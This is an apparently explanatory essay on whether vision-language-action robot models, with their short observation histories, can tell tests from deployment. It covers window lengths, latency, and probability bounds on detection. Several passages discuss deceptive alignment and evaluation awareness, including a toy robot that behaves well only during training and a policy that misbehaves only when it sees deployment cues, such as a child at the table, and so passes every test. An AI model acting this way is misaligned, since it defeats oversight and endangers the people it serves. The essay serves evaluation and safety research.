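# Short observation histories in vision-language-action robot models and the ability to tell training from deployment

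## Robot action models, and why telling training from deployment matters

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with RT-2, which expressed robot actions as text tokens so that one network could produce both words and movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys later models that fold laundry, make espresso and clean homes that were not in their training data.

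Most of these models choose each movement from the present moment alone, which matters for safety testing. An AI system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only when tested. Language models can often tell the two apart, but whether a robot model that retains little or nothing of the past could too is an open question that almost nobody has studied directly.

### One control step

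Picture a kitchen robot with one arm, a camera over the table, another on the wrist, and the instruction "clear the table". Two plates and a mug stand in front of it. At time $t$ the model receives the two images, the instruction and the joint state, meaning the angles of the arm's joints and the opening of its gripper. From these it computes an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Kadam and Parsa write the step as

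$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

where $I_t$ stands for the images, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, $q_t$ for the joint state and $H$ for the number of actions in the chunk. The function $\pi$ is the policy. Given an observation, it assigns probabilities to possible chunks, and the robot carries out one of them. In Nvidia's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, a chunk has 16 actions. For the kitchen robot, one chunk might bring the gripper halfway to the mug. Then the cameras supply new images and the computation starts afresh.

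Every term in $o_t$ has the same time index, so the policy is memoryless and uses no earlier observations. If two moments have the same images, instruction and joint state, the policy gives the same probabilities, whether the mug in the gripper is the first of the evening or the fortieth of a long test day. A policy's observation window is the stretch of observations it receives. In most VLAs, this window covers a single moment or a fraction of a second, partly because longer histories take more computation to process.

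Some robots split the work between two models. A slower planner picks the next subtask, such as "put the mug in the rack", and a faster controller turns it into motion. Kadam and Parsa's general formula for such robots gives the planner all the images since the start and the controller only the current ones. A claim about what "the robot" can notice may therefore be true of only one of the two models.

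### Demonstrations, trials and ordinary use

An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting arrangement to success, failure or timeout. VLAs are trained mainly on demonstrations, which are recordings of episodes in which a person controls the arm remotely, for example to clear a table. The training procedure gives the network a recorded moment, compares the chunk it predicts with what the person did next, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. The arm doesn't move during this process. So for a model trained purely by imitation, being in training means processing moments from episodes that a person controlled, and its outputs affect only its own weights.

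A rollout is an episode in which the trained policy itself controls the arm. Some rollouts are evaluation trials, in which engineers set the table, start the robot, record whether it succeeded, and set the table again. Others happen in deployment, where a household wants its table cleared. In the simplest case, the weights stay fixed in both, and the same cameras provide the same kinds of input. The two differ in their surroundings and in what people do with the result.

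But deployment and training have begun to overlap. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one VLA on 16 two-armed robots, collected the robots' own rollouts along with human interventions, retrained the shared model on them and redeployed it. Average success over eight tasks reached 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar loop with up to 96 robots. Operators mark each episode as a success or a failure and reset the scene, and the model is trained to imitate actions from the successful episodes, with extra weight on stretches that resemble the lead-up to a failure. The final evaluation was still separate, with 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no training data.

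"Deployment" is a slightly loose term for these fleets, since no household has an operator standing by to reset the table. Still, a kitchen robot in such a fleet could clear a family's table on Tuesday and run on Friday with weights trained partly on that episode. Some policies also learn from simulated and real demonstrations together, as in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025), so an image that looks computer-generated doesn't necessarily indicate a test.

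### Knowing about tests, and knowing that this is one

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on language models. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its current circumstances. *Taken out of context* (2023) includes in this the ability to recognise whether the model is being tested or used. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming AI, distinguishes general knowledge from the ability to apply it to the model's own situation. A VLA may well have learned from the web that laboratories test robots in mock kitchens, but situational awareness would mean recognising that the kitchen it is in is a mock one and that the robot under test is the one it controls.

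Evaluation awareness is the narrower ability to recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) distinguish this capability from a model's propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer. They showed 12 language models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

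How often a model mentions that it is being evaluated is a poor guide to how often it can recognise an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, the newer model identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for its predecessor. Yet it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, against 11.0% for its predecessor. Both measurements depend on words, and a VLA that outputs only movements produces no answers or written reasoning to examine.

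### Why deception needs something to go on

Deceptive alignment means behaving as intended because of being trained or tested, while having other goals that would guide behaviour elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term and illustrates it with a toy robot on a three-by-three grid. The designers want the robot to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible. The first two episodes are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, the designers' procedure permanently changes its goal to A. Its goal can't change after training. The robot therefore reaches B three times if it goes to A in both training episodes and to B afterwards, but only once if it goes to B in the first episode.

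The example assumes the robot knows all this, including which episode it is in. Without that last piece of knowledge, it loses most of the advantage. If all five episodes look identical, the robot has to follow one rule in all of them. Always choosing A gives no visits to B, always choosing B gives one, and tossing a weighted coin each time gives at best about 1.13 on average. The coin would do better if deployment ran to thousands of episodes, so not every deceptive strategy requires the robot to recognize which episode it is in. But to get the full three visits, it needs some way to tell when people check and correct it and when they do not.

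Telling training from deployment would not be enough for deceptive alignment either. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* lists other conditions, which have little to do with camera input: a goal that extends beyond a single weight update, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of correction will eventually go away. The paper leaves unclear what would produce such a goal, and a network trained to copy demonstrators chunk by chunk is not an obvious candidate to have one.

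### What there is to notice, and what noticing means

The kitchen robot might pick up three kinds of information about its situation. The first is episode structure: how far the clearing has got, how long it has taken, and whether an earlier attempt ended and someone laid the table again. The second is evaluation cues, such as tape marks showing where the plates go at the start of each trial, or an engineer with a clipboard. The third is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a policy's training data and those it receives in use, such as a patterned tablecloth when every demonstration had a bare table. Distribution shift is not a reliable sign of deployment, because a strange tablecloth may turn up in a laboratory trial, and a deployed robot may work for months in a kitchen that looks just like the one in its demonstrations.

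"Notice" could mean three things here. The tape marks are present in the input if the camera resolves them. The policy uses them if they affect what the arm does, for example if peeling off the tape makes the grasps worse. It represents them as a sign of a test only if they produce an internal state that stands for "this is a trial", which the clipboard would also produce. A policy could use the tape to find the plates without having any such state, or have the state and still move the arm exactly as before.

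*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can accurately predict a VLA's progress through an episode by tracking the look of the scene rather than the instructed task. The researchers studied π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, using a probe, a simple linear formula fitted to the network's internal activations. The probe predicted how much of an episode remained and accounted for 95% of the variation. When the researchers swapped the object in the instruction, "apple" for "pear", but left the images alone, the probe's output hardly changed. Another probe, trained on swapped instructions as well, did respond to the swap but accounted for only 33% of the variation.

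They also edited the activations to make the episode register as a fifth further along. The edit disappeared in the later layers, and the arm's actions did not shift towards those of the later moment. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress can be read from the model but not steered. Their conclusion fits the test, but the test covered only one direction at one layer in five demonstrations, and the policy may still use progress in a form the probe missed. *VLA-Trace* (2026) describes the same gap in research on VLA representations generally, which shows what a model encodes but leaves open whether the model uses that information to choose an action.

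Research on language models faces a similar difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A probe could do this using any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts. Donnelly and colleagues trained a language model to add a marker to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Neither linear probes nor two other methods for reading activations reliably predicted the marker.

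### How direct the evidence is

No published study appears to have tested a VLA for evaluation awareness. The closest is *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark of general vision-language models used as robot controllers. It gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which a hazard in the scene makes a harmless instruction dangerous, such as clearing away a kitchen knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. The settings ranged from a single chat question to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. A classifier applied to the models' visible reasoning flagged suspicion of a test in 19% of the episodes that called for a single answer and 6% of those with step-by-step control.

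The experiment does not support attributing the lower rate of suspicion in the simulator to short observation history, although the models there received camera frames from only their last three turns and none of their earlier reasoning. Alt varied the interface, not the length of the history, and suspicion was more common in the single-answer settings, where the model had just one image or description of the scene and a note of the robot's last actions. Most of the suspicion also came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries showed none on the hazardous tasks, and the GPT models seldom returned any reasoning. The design of the tasks suggests that history can reduce suspicion as well as raise it. Early versions presented the hazard immediately and often aroused suspicion, so Alt put one or two harmless chores before it.

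DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion that it was being tested and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and refusal. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that when a task itself makes a language model suspicious, the test still represents deployment reasonably well, provided the same tasks occur there, because they would raise the same suspicion. SayDo cannot show whether this holds for robots, because all of its episodes were tests.

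These models also differ from a VLA. They reason in words and call ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place", while separate software moves the arm. This makes them more like the planner in a two-level robot than a network that turns pixels into joint movements. A direct test on a VLA would need recordings from trials and from real households that match closely in task and layout. Since most VLAs don't produce text, the test would also have to look for signs that the model distinguishes the two settings in its activations or in the way the arm moves.

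## How much of the past robot models observe, and why it is so little

To state a policy's observation window exactly, one has to know which sensors have a history, how many readings each supplies and how far apart in time those readings are. If a sensor supplies $K$ readings spaced $s$ seconds apart, then at time $t$ the policy receives

$$(o_{t-(K-1)s},\ \dots,\ o_{t-s},\ o_t)$$

and the oldest reading is $(K-1)s$ seconds old. A memoryless policy has $K=1$ for every sensor. When Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, added memory to Physical Intelligence's π0.6, they first trained it on six observations one second apart, so its oldest image was five seconds old.

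Because the frames are spaced apart, short events can fall between them. An engineer's hand that enters and leaves the picture within a second may not appear in any of the six images. *CondenseVLA* (Hong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists such missed events as one drawback of sampling at fixed intervals.

The length of the history can also differ between sensors. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives up to a minute of history from only one camera, which is mounted on the head of the real robot. Its wrist cameras and joint state have $K=1$. If the kitchen robot worked this way, and only the wrist camera had recorded a chip in the mug ten seconds ago, the chip would no longer be in the robot's input, but views of the whole table from up to a minute ago would be.

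Two other lengths are easy to confuse with the observation window. One is the action chunk, the stretch of future movement that a model outputs at once. *CLIFT* (2026) fine-tunes Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind model, to control a humanoid. The policy receives two current head-camera images and the state of the body, outputs 1.6 seconds of movement, and computes the next chunk only when the robot has finished the current one. It receives no past images, and by the end of each chunk the robot is acting on images that are 1.6 seconds old.

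The other is the context length of the backbone, the pretrained vision-language model inside a VLA. Context length is the maximum number of tokens (the small units into which the backbone divides text and images) that the backbone can process at once. SimpleMemVLA's backbone accepts about 262,000 tokens. A long context can hold a long history of observations, but most designers have left nearly all of that capacity unused.

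### Windows of named models

| Model | Frames per camera | Oldest image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (2023), Octo (2024) | one or a few | under 1 s | Yin and colleagues |
| OpenVLA and π0 (2024), π0.5, GR00T N1 and Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) | 1 | current | Torne and colleagues |
| π0.6 with MEM (March 2026) | 6, later up to 18 | 5 s, later up to 54 s | Torne and colleagues |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device (July 2026 set-up) | 1 | current | *CLIFT* |
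| SimpleMemVLA (September 2026, real robot) | up to 120, one camera only | 60 s | Yin and colleagues |
| CondenseVLA (October 2026) | 10 or 20 past steps, plus the current one | depends on the control rate | Hong and colleagues |

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, takes up to six frames from each of up to four cameras, spaced one second apart, along with the joint states from the same moments (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). Training omits the past frames from 30% of examples, so the model also learns to act without them, and its fastest configuration uses no history. How much of the past π0.7 observes is therefore partly a setting that an engineer chooses at deployment. Any claim that it can or can't detect something has to specify that setting.

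π0.7 also receives a little of its own recent plan. The robot keeps moving while the model computes, so the model takes the actions already under way as an input and continues from them. In training, these covered at most 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. That is enough to join two movements smoothly and too little to say much about the episode. The planner that supplies π0.7 with subtasks has a different input again, which includes the list of subtasks so far.

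The table omits Gemini Robotics 2.5 and Physical Intelligence's latest models, both of which arrived in late 2026, because no window length appears to be public for either. Gemini Robotics 2.5 pairs a planner with a controller, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Physical Intelligence has offered its latest models to outside developers since October, according to its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

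Even with those gaps, one company has clearly lengthened the history its models observe. π0 and π0.5 received no past images, while π0.7, a general-purpose model, receives about five seconds of them. The minute-long windows are in research systems, and one of these, SimpleMemVLA, was trained separately for each set of tasks.

### What each extra frame costs

An encoder cuts every camera image into small patches and turns them into tokens for the backbone. Without any compression, the number of image tokens is

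$$N = \text{tokens per image} \times \text{cameras} \times \text{frames per camera}.$$

Suppose a robot has four cameras and each image becomes 256 tokens. One moment then takes 1,024 tokens, and six moments take 6,144. A minute of history takes 61,440 tokens at one frame a second and about three million at 50 frames a second.

Computing time can grow faster than the token count. The backbone's attention layers compare tokens with one another, so six times as many tokens means up to 36 times as many comparisons. In other parts of the network, computing time grows only in proportion to the token count. Torne and colleagues note that in most VLAs, images already account for the largest share of the computation.

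All of this computation has to fit into the time the robot can wait. While the model computes, the arm carries out actions chosen from older images, so if a mug slips, the arm can't respond until the next chunk arrives. Torne and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred milliseconds. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to handle a delay of 240 milliseconds, which is within that limit. In that time the arm carries out 12 of the 50 actions in a chunk.

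With three cameras and no history, π0.7 needs 38 milliseconds on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. If computing time rose in proportion to the number of moments, six moments would take 228 milliseconds, just inside the 240, and seven would take 266. This crude estimate may be too high, because some of the 38 milliseconds goes into generating the actions, which doesn't depend on the history, but attention could make the total higher.

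The measurement in *MEM* roughly agrees. Torne and colleagues timed π0.6 with four cameras on one H100. When they encoded past frames one by one and passed them all to the backbone, a history of more than a few time steps pushed the delay above the limit that earlier work had found acceptable for delicate tasks. With their own video encoder, the model could take in many more frames and stay under that limit.

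Their encoder saves time both in the backbone and in its own layers. It combines information across frames, then passes the backbone only the tokens for the current moment. In the example above, the backbone would still get 1,024 tokens, however long the history. Inside the encoder, each patch is compared with other patches in the same frame and, in some layers, with the same patch in other frames. For $n$ patches per frame and $K$ frames, a layer that does both makes on the order of $Kn^2 + nK^2$ comparisons instead of $n^2K^2$. With 256 patches and six frames, that is about 0.4 million instead of 2.4 million.

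The slowdown from plain stacking also varies between models. Hong and colleagues cite a result from HAMLET, an earlier memory design, in which four additional past frames slowed the model by about 35%. That is far less than a fivefold slowdown, but they still consider it serious. CondenseVLA avoids most of it by storing the features the backbone computed for earlier frames, so the backbone processes only one new frame at each step.

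### Is latency still a hard limit?

Physical Intelligence says in its account of MEM that keeping a full history in context over minutes or hours is infeasible. Yin and colleagues argue that a model can now process a minute of history directly, contrary to the assumption behind most memory designs. In their setup, one camera at two frames a second gives 120 frames in a minute. The backbone merges neighbouring frames in pairs, leaving 60 units of 88 to 90 tokens each, including a written timestamp, or about 5,300 tokens. The current wrist images and the text bring the total to roughly 5,600, or 2% of the available context.

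The four-camera example needed eleven times as many tokens as SimpleMemVLA for the same minute, mostly because it keeps more detail. SimpleMemVLA spends about 40 tokens on a past frame and keeps history from only one camera. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to, since one concerns a full record from all the cameras and the other a sparse record from one. Even the larger figure would fit into a context of 262,000 tokens, so for a minute of history the difficulty is processing time.

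On processing time, Yin and colleagues report the following for one H100:

| Input | Delay when the model reprocesses everything | Delay when it reuses earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | about 0.65 s | – |
| 60 seconds of history | 1.02 s | 0.68 s |
| 45 minutes of history | 32.1 s | 1.18 s |

The results in the right-hand column are possible because two successive decisions share almost all of their history. While the robot is still carrying out the previous chunk, the model processes the shared part and stores the intermediate results. When the next decision is due, it has only the newest frames and the instruction left to process. The 45-minute input was artificial, built to test the timing, and no robot completed a 45-minute task with it.

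A minute of sparse history adds only about 0.03 seconds of delay to SimpleMemVLA, which already takes 0.65 seconds with a single frame. That is well over twice the 240 milliseconds that π0.7 is trained to tolerate, probably in part because SimpleMemVLA writes a sentence naming the current subtask before it generates any movement. On the real robot, it carries out 16 actions at 25 a second before it needs a new chunk, so each decision takes 0.68 seconds and produces 0.64 seconds of movement. That may be acceptable for moving blocks on a table, but it would be slow for catching a slipping mug, even without a history.

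If the additional 0.03 seconds carried over to a faster model, it would use an eighth of a 240-millisecond budget. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model as fast as π0.7, and the stored results also take up memory on the processor. Still, this result and the MEM measurement suggest that latency is no longer a reason for a VLA to have no history at all. Five seconds of history from four cameras fits within the latency budget, and a minute of sparsely sampled frames from one camera very likely does too. Latency still rules out a dense, detailed record from every camera over many minutes.

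All of these timings come from an H100, and many robots carry much weaker hardware. Developers can instead run the model on a remote server, as Physical Intelligence offers to do for its customers and Google DeepMind does with Gemini Robotics 2.5. Network delay then takes up part of the time available, as UA.News notes of the Google model.

VLAs built for navigation suggest that short observation histories are also partly a matter of habit. Kadam and Parsa describe NaVid, which uses its video history directly as context, and StreamVLN, which combines a sliding window of recent frames with a slower memory and reuses stored results to limit delay. A robot navigating a building obviously needs to know where it has been. Designers of robot arms have had less reason to think their robots need this information, because much of a tabletop task is visible at any moment.

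### More history has often meant worse performance

Longer observation windows have often made policies perform worse. Torne and colleagues mention numerous earlier studies in which adding memory had this effect. One cause is causal confusion, in which a policy learns to rely on something that predicts the demonstrator's action but isn't a reason for it. Physical Intelligence warns that a poorly designed memory can make such false associations worse. Hong and colleagues' simpler explanation is that neighbouring frames are nearly identical and mostly add noise.

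The harm isn't inevitable. With MEM, π0.6 performed about as well as the version without memory on a range of difficult tasks that don't require memory, such as folding shirts and building cardboard boxes. Torne and colleagues credit their training data, which mixed demonstrations of varying quality and speed with videos from the internet. That explanation is plausible, but their comparison tested the effect of when the video encoder was added, on tasks that do require memory. A π0.6 that went through the same robot pretraining without memory, and got the encoder only in the last stage of training, did substantially worse on those tasks than the model that had the encoder from the start.

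This result helps explain why short windows persist. A developer who has already trained a large single-frame model can't expect the full benefit from raising $K$ only at the end. To find out how much memory helps, the developer may have to repeat the most expensive part of training with more images in every example, even though earlier attempts went badly.

### Common tests seldom reward memory

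The usual tests have given developers little reason to take that risk. Models with no history nearly solve LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the scores that Yin and colleagues collected, OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA without a memory, succeeds in 97.1% of trials. SimpleMemVLA, with its 30-second window, succeeds in 97.5%, a difference of eight trials out of 2,000.

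The two score almost the same even on LIBERO's "Long" tasks, at 94.5% and 95.0%. A task can have many steps and still require no memory if the scene shows which steps remain. Clearing a table is mostly like this, since the objects still on the table are the ones left to clear.

A model can score well on LIBERO and still do poorly when the information it needs disappears from view, so a developer who tests only on LIBERO would miss this weakness. π0 reaches 94.2% on LIBERO. In the RememberColor tasks of MIKASA-Robo, a benchmark designed to test memory, the robot is shown a colour and must later pick the matching object. π0 succeeds in 35% of trials with three candidates, 22% with five and 15% with nine, while picking at random would give 33%, 20% and 11%.

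Physical Intelligence says that robot demonstrations usually last only a few minutes and take place under tight control partly because good memory is hard to build. Short demonstrations in turn make memory look unnecessary. That view may be changing, since three of the four memory benchmarks on which Yin and colleagues tested SimpleMemVLA (RMBench, RoboMME and RoboMemArena) came out in 2026.

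## What a longer history adds when two situations look alike

A longer history helps a policy tell a test from deployment only if the extra observations differ between the two. We can state this exactly using probability theory. The kitchen robot's experience can come from source $T$, for training and tests, or source $D$, for deployment. Each source produces a long stream of images, joint states and instructions. The observation window is a function that selects what the policy receives at a given moment from the stream so far.

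The rule for memoryless policies also applies to a window of any length. If a moment from $T$ and a moment from $D$ produce the same window, the policy gives the same probabilities in both, and more training doesn't change this. Yin and colleagues make the same point about ordinary tasks, where a policy that receives only the current image can't reliably act correctly in two states that look identical but require different actions. The rule assumes that the weights are the same in both cases and the window includes anything the policy has stored from earlier, such as a written summary.

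### The best possible guess

A real robot almost never receives exactly the same window twice, so what matters is how often each source produces each kind of window. The total variation distance measures this. It is the largest gap, over every possible set of windows $A$, between how often $T$ and $D$ produce a window from that set:

$$\mathrm{TV}(T, D) = \max_A\, |T(A) - D(A)|$$

A distance of 0 means both sources produce the same windows equally often, and a distance of 1 means they have no windows in common. If tape marks are visible in 70% of test windows and 20% of deployment windows, and nothing else distinguishes the two, the distance is 0.5.

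When a window is equally likely to have come from either source, the best possible guess is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(T, D).$$

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives this formula from the best strategy, which is to guess whichever source produces the window more often. In the tape example, this means guessing "test" when the tape is visible and "deployment" otherwise. The guess is right for 70% of test windows and 80% of deployment windows, or 75% overall, which matches the formula.

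The same distance limits how differently a policy can behave in testing and deployment. The share of moments in which it makes a given kind of movement can be higher in deployment than in testing by at most $\mathrm{TV}(T, D)$. If the distance is 0.1, a policy that handles knives dangerously in 12% of deployment moments must also do so in at least 2% of test moments. At that 2% rate, engineers would need about 150 independent test moments for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, according to a formula from Srivastava.

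Even when the distance is small, a few windows can reveal deployment with certainty, because the distance is an average over all windows. Suppose one deployment window in a hundred shows a child at the table, no test window does, and the two sources are otherwise the same. The distance is then 0.01, and the best guess is right 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But whenever the child is in view, the robot must be in deployment, so a policy that misbehaved only then would pass every test.

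The accuracy formula also holds only when test and deployment are equally likely. If a robot spends 99 moments in deployment for every moment in a test, always guessing "deployment" is right 99% of the time. A frame that favours a test by 1.5:1 lowers the odds of deployment only from 99:1 to 66:1, so the best guess is still "deployment". The limit on behaviour doesn't depend on these proportions.

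### A longer window contains at least as much information

Now let the window grow from the current moment to the last six. Anyone guessing from six moments can ignore five of them, so the best guess can't get worse. If a short window is always part of a longer one, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(T_{\text{short}}, D_{\text{short}}) \le \mathrm{TV}(T_{\text{long}}, D_{\text{long}}),$$

where the subscripts give the window through which one observes each source. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state the related rule for Shannon's measure of information, known as the data processing inequality: no computation on a piece of data can increase the information it carries about something else.

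A longer history is guaranteed to be at least as informative as a shorter one only if it contains the shorter one. Six frames spaced one second apart don't contain all 50 frames that a camera recorded during the last second, so neither window is guaranteed to be more informative. An engineer who shrinks the images to make room for more history could also lose the detail that revealed the test.

The inequality concerns the information available in the window, and a trained network may extract far less. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would reveal them, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about the plans.

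Robot policies can fail in a similar way with much simpler material. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small policies to move from 0 to a goal at either −1 or +1. Each policy was shown the goal only once, at a random moment, but received the full history, so the goal was always in its input. Success still fell as episodes became longer, and more demonstrations seemed to stop helping after a point. In the tasks with images, a policy that received every past frame never succeeded, so Dashora and colleagues had to give it a spaced-out selection of frames for their comparison.

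The ideal guesser in the formula knows exactly how often each source produces each window, whereas a VLA may have learned little about what its own deployment looks like. Imitation training also does not push the network to tell test from deployment if both call for the same movements. The network could still learn to do so as a by-product of its earlier training on images and text, or because the cue also helps it predict the movement.

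### Ten frames are rarely ten pieces of evidence

How much a longer window adds depends on how far its frames repeat one another. Start with even odds, and suppose that a frame is 1.5 times as likely to come from deployment as from a test. The odds become 1.5 to 1, which is 60% confidence. If ten frames each favour deployment by this much and are independent, meaning that within either source one frame says nothing about the next, the odds multiply:

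$$1.5^{10} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1, \qquad \text{or about 98\% confidence.}$$

If the ten frames are so alike that they count as only three, the odds are $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ to 1, or about 77%.

These figures apply when every frame favours deployment, which happens less often than one might expect. Suppose the evidence in each frame is a cue that appears in 60% of deployment frames and 40% of test frames, such as a person standing near the table. Seeing the cue favours deployment by 1.5 to 1, and not seeing it favours a test by as much. Even in deployment, ten independent frames would all contain the cue only about six times in a thousand. Most windows are mixed, so the best guess is right much less often than the 98% suggests:

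| Window | Confidence when every frame favours deployment | Average accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 60% | 60% |
| 10 independent frames | 98% | 73% |
| 10 frames that count as 3 | 77% | 65% |

A standard formula in statistics gives a rough idea of what "counting as three" involves. If every pair among $n$ measurements from one source has correlation $\rho$, together they are worth about

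$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten frames count as three when $\rho$ is about 0.26. When it is 0.9, they count as 1.1, and ten frames that all favour deployment raise the confidence from 60% to only 61%.

Adjacent video frames are probably closer to the last of these figures. At 50 frames a second, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels half a centimetre between frames, while the table, walls and lighting don't change. A patterned tablecloth that suggests a home in one frame will still be there in the next, and seeing it again adds almost nothing. Designers of robot memory already treat such frames as redundant. Dashora and colleagues use a vision-language model to mark the frames worth remembering, then drop repeats from each run of consecutive marked frames. Yin and colleagues sample their video at the lowest rate that doesn't skip a decisive event.

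Spacing out the frames helps a model notice things that change, such as who is in the room, but adds little about things that stay the same, such as a tablecloth. For those, seeing a second kitchen would be more useful than another hour in the first.

### When one frame is enough, and when no single frame helps

At one extreme, a single frame is enough to tell the two situations apart. If every test takes place under a sign with the laboratory's name, the sign is always in view, and no home has one, then the distance is already 1 for a memoryless policy and a longer history adds nothing. The sign is a single-frame cue, meaning evidence visible in one image. Simulated camera images may come close to this case when the alternative is a real kitchen.

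At the other extreme, no single frame is informative and only a comparison between frames helps. Suppose the mug can stand in any of ten places. At home it starts each evening in a random one. In the laboratory, engineers choose a place at random in the morning and return the mug to it before every trial that day. A single image of the starting arrangement can't distinguish the two settings, because each place is equally likely in both. But two starting arrangements from the same day in the laboratory always match, while two from successive evenings at home match one time in ten. Seeing two arrangements instead of one therefore raises the distance from 0 to 0.9, and the best guess is right 95% of the time. With three arrangements it is right 99.5% of the time.

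The repeated position is a sequence cue, visible only by comparing several moments or episodes. It also shows that dependence between observations can add information as well as remove it. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves that the total variation distance for $N$ independent samples is at most $N$ times the distance for one, so if one sample reveals nothing, more samples reveal nothing either. The proof concerns detecting tampering with a deployed system from a language model's outputs. It doesn't apply to the mug, because in the laboratory each starting position determines the next, so the positions aren't independent.

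A policy needs information from two episodes to use this cue. Five seconds of history from one episode is no more useful here than a single frame. A one-minute window would help only if the robot finished a trial and the engineers reset the table within that minute, or if the policy had cross-episode memory, meaning stored information that persists after an episode ends.

### A robot in a corridor

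Planning researchers use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) to model robots that can't observe everything they need to know. In a POMDP, the robot's actions change the state of the world with certain probabilities, and each observation may fit several states. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot navigating an office building. Without memory, it has to do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Whether the kitchen robot is in a test or in deployment can also be part of the hidden state.

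Their smallest example shows how memory helps a robot work out where it is. Four squares lie in a row from west to east. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot at the end of the row stays put if it tries to move past it. The robot is equally likely to start on any of the three identical squares. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so the probabilities are now 10% for the first square and 45% each for the second and fourth. It moves east again, still doesn't see the goal, and the probability that it is on the fourth square rises to 74%. The view has been the same throughout, so a robot without memory couldn't tell that the fourth square had become more likely.

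These probabilities make up the robot's belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief state contains all the information the past provides about the present state, so the robot doesn't have to keep the observations themselves. If a policy also carries a stored summary forward, the length of its observation window can therefore understate how much it retains. When frames are independent, the robot only needs to store the odds of test against deployment, a single number that it could update for months. In the mug example, it would also have to store where the mug last stood.

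In a POMDP, actions can also gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that looks for a landmark or reads signs on a wall. A kitchen robot might turn its wrist camera towards the room and bring the engineer with the clipboard into view. How much the camera recordings differ between test and deployment therefore depends on how the policy moves as well as on the two places.

### The absent-minded driver

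The corridor robot forgets nothing, and its only problem is that part of the world is hidden. A memoryless policy also loses what it has already observed, which game theorists call imperfect recall. They group situations that a decision maker can't tell apart into an information set, and a strategy has to prescribe the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, in every situation in the set. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player has perfect recall if the current information set is always enough to reconstruct which sets came before and what the player did in them.

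Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, examine an extreme case. A driver leaving a bar at night must take the second motorway exit to get home, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. Getting home requires continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second, so a driver who always takes the same action can't get home. He gets 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he always continues.

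A random rule does better. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the average payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. This is the same effect that let the toy robot on the three-by-three grid gain a little from tossing a weighted coin when all its episodes looked alike. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that a decision maker with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise, even when much of the world is hidden. A VLA that draws its action chunks from a probability distribution can use such a rule, although imitation training wouldn't choose the probabilities for this purpose.

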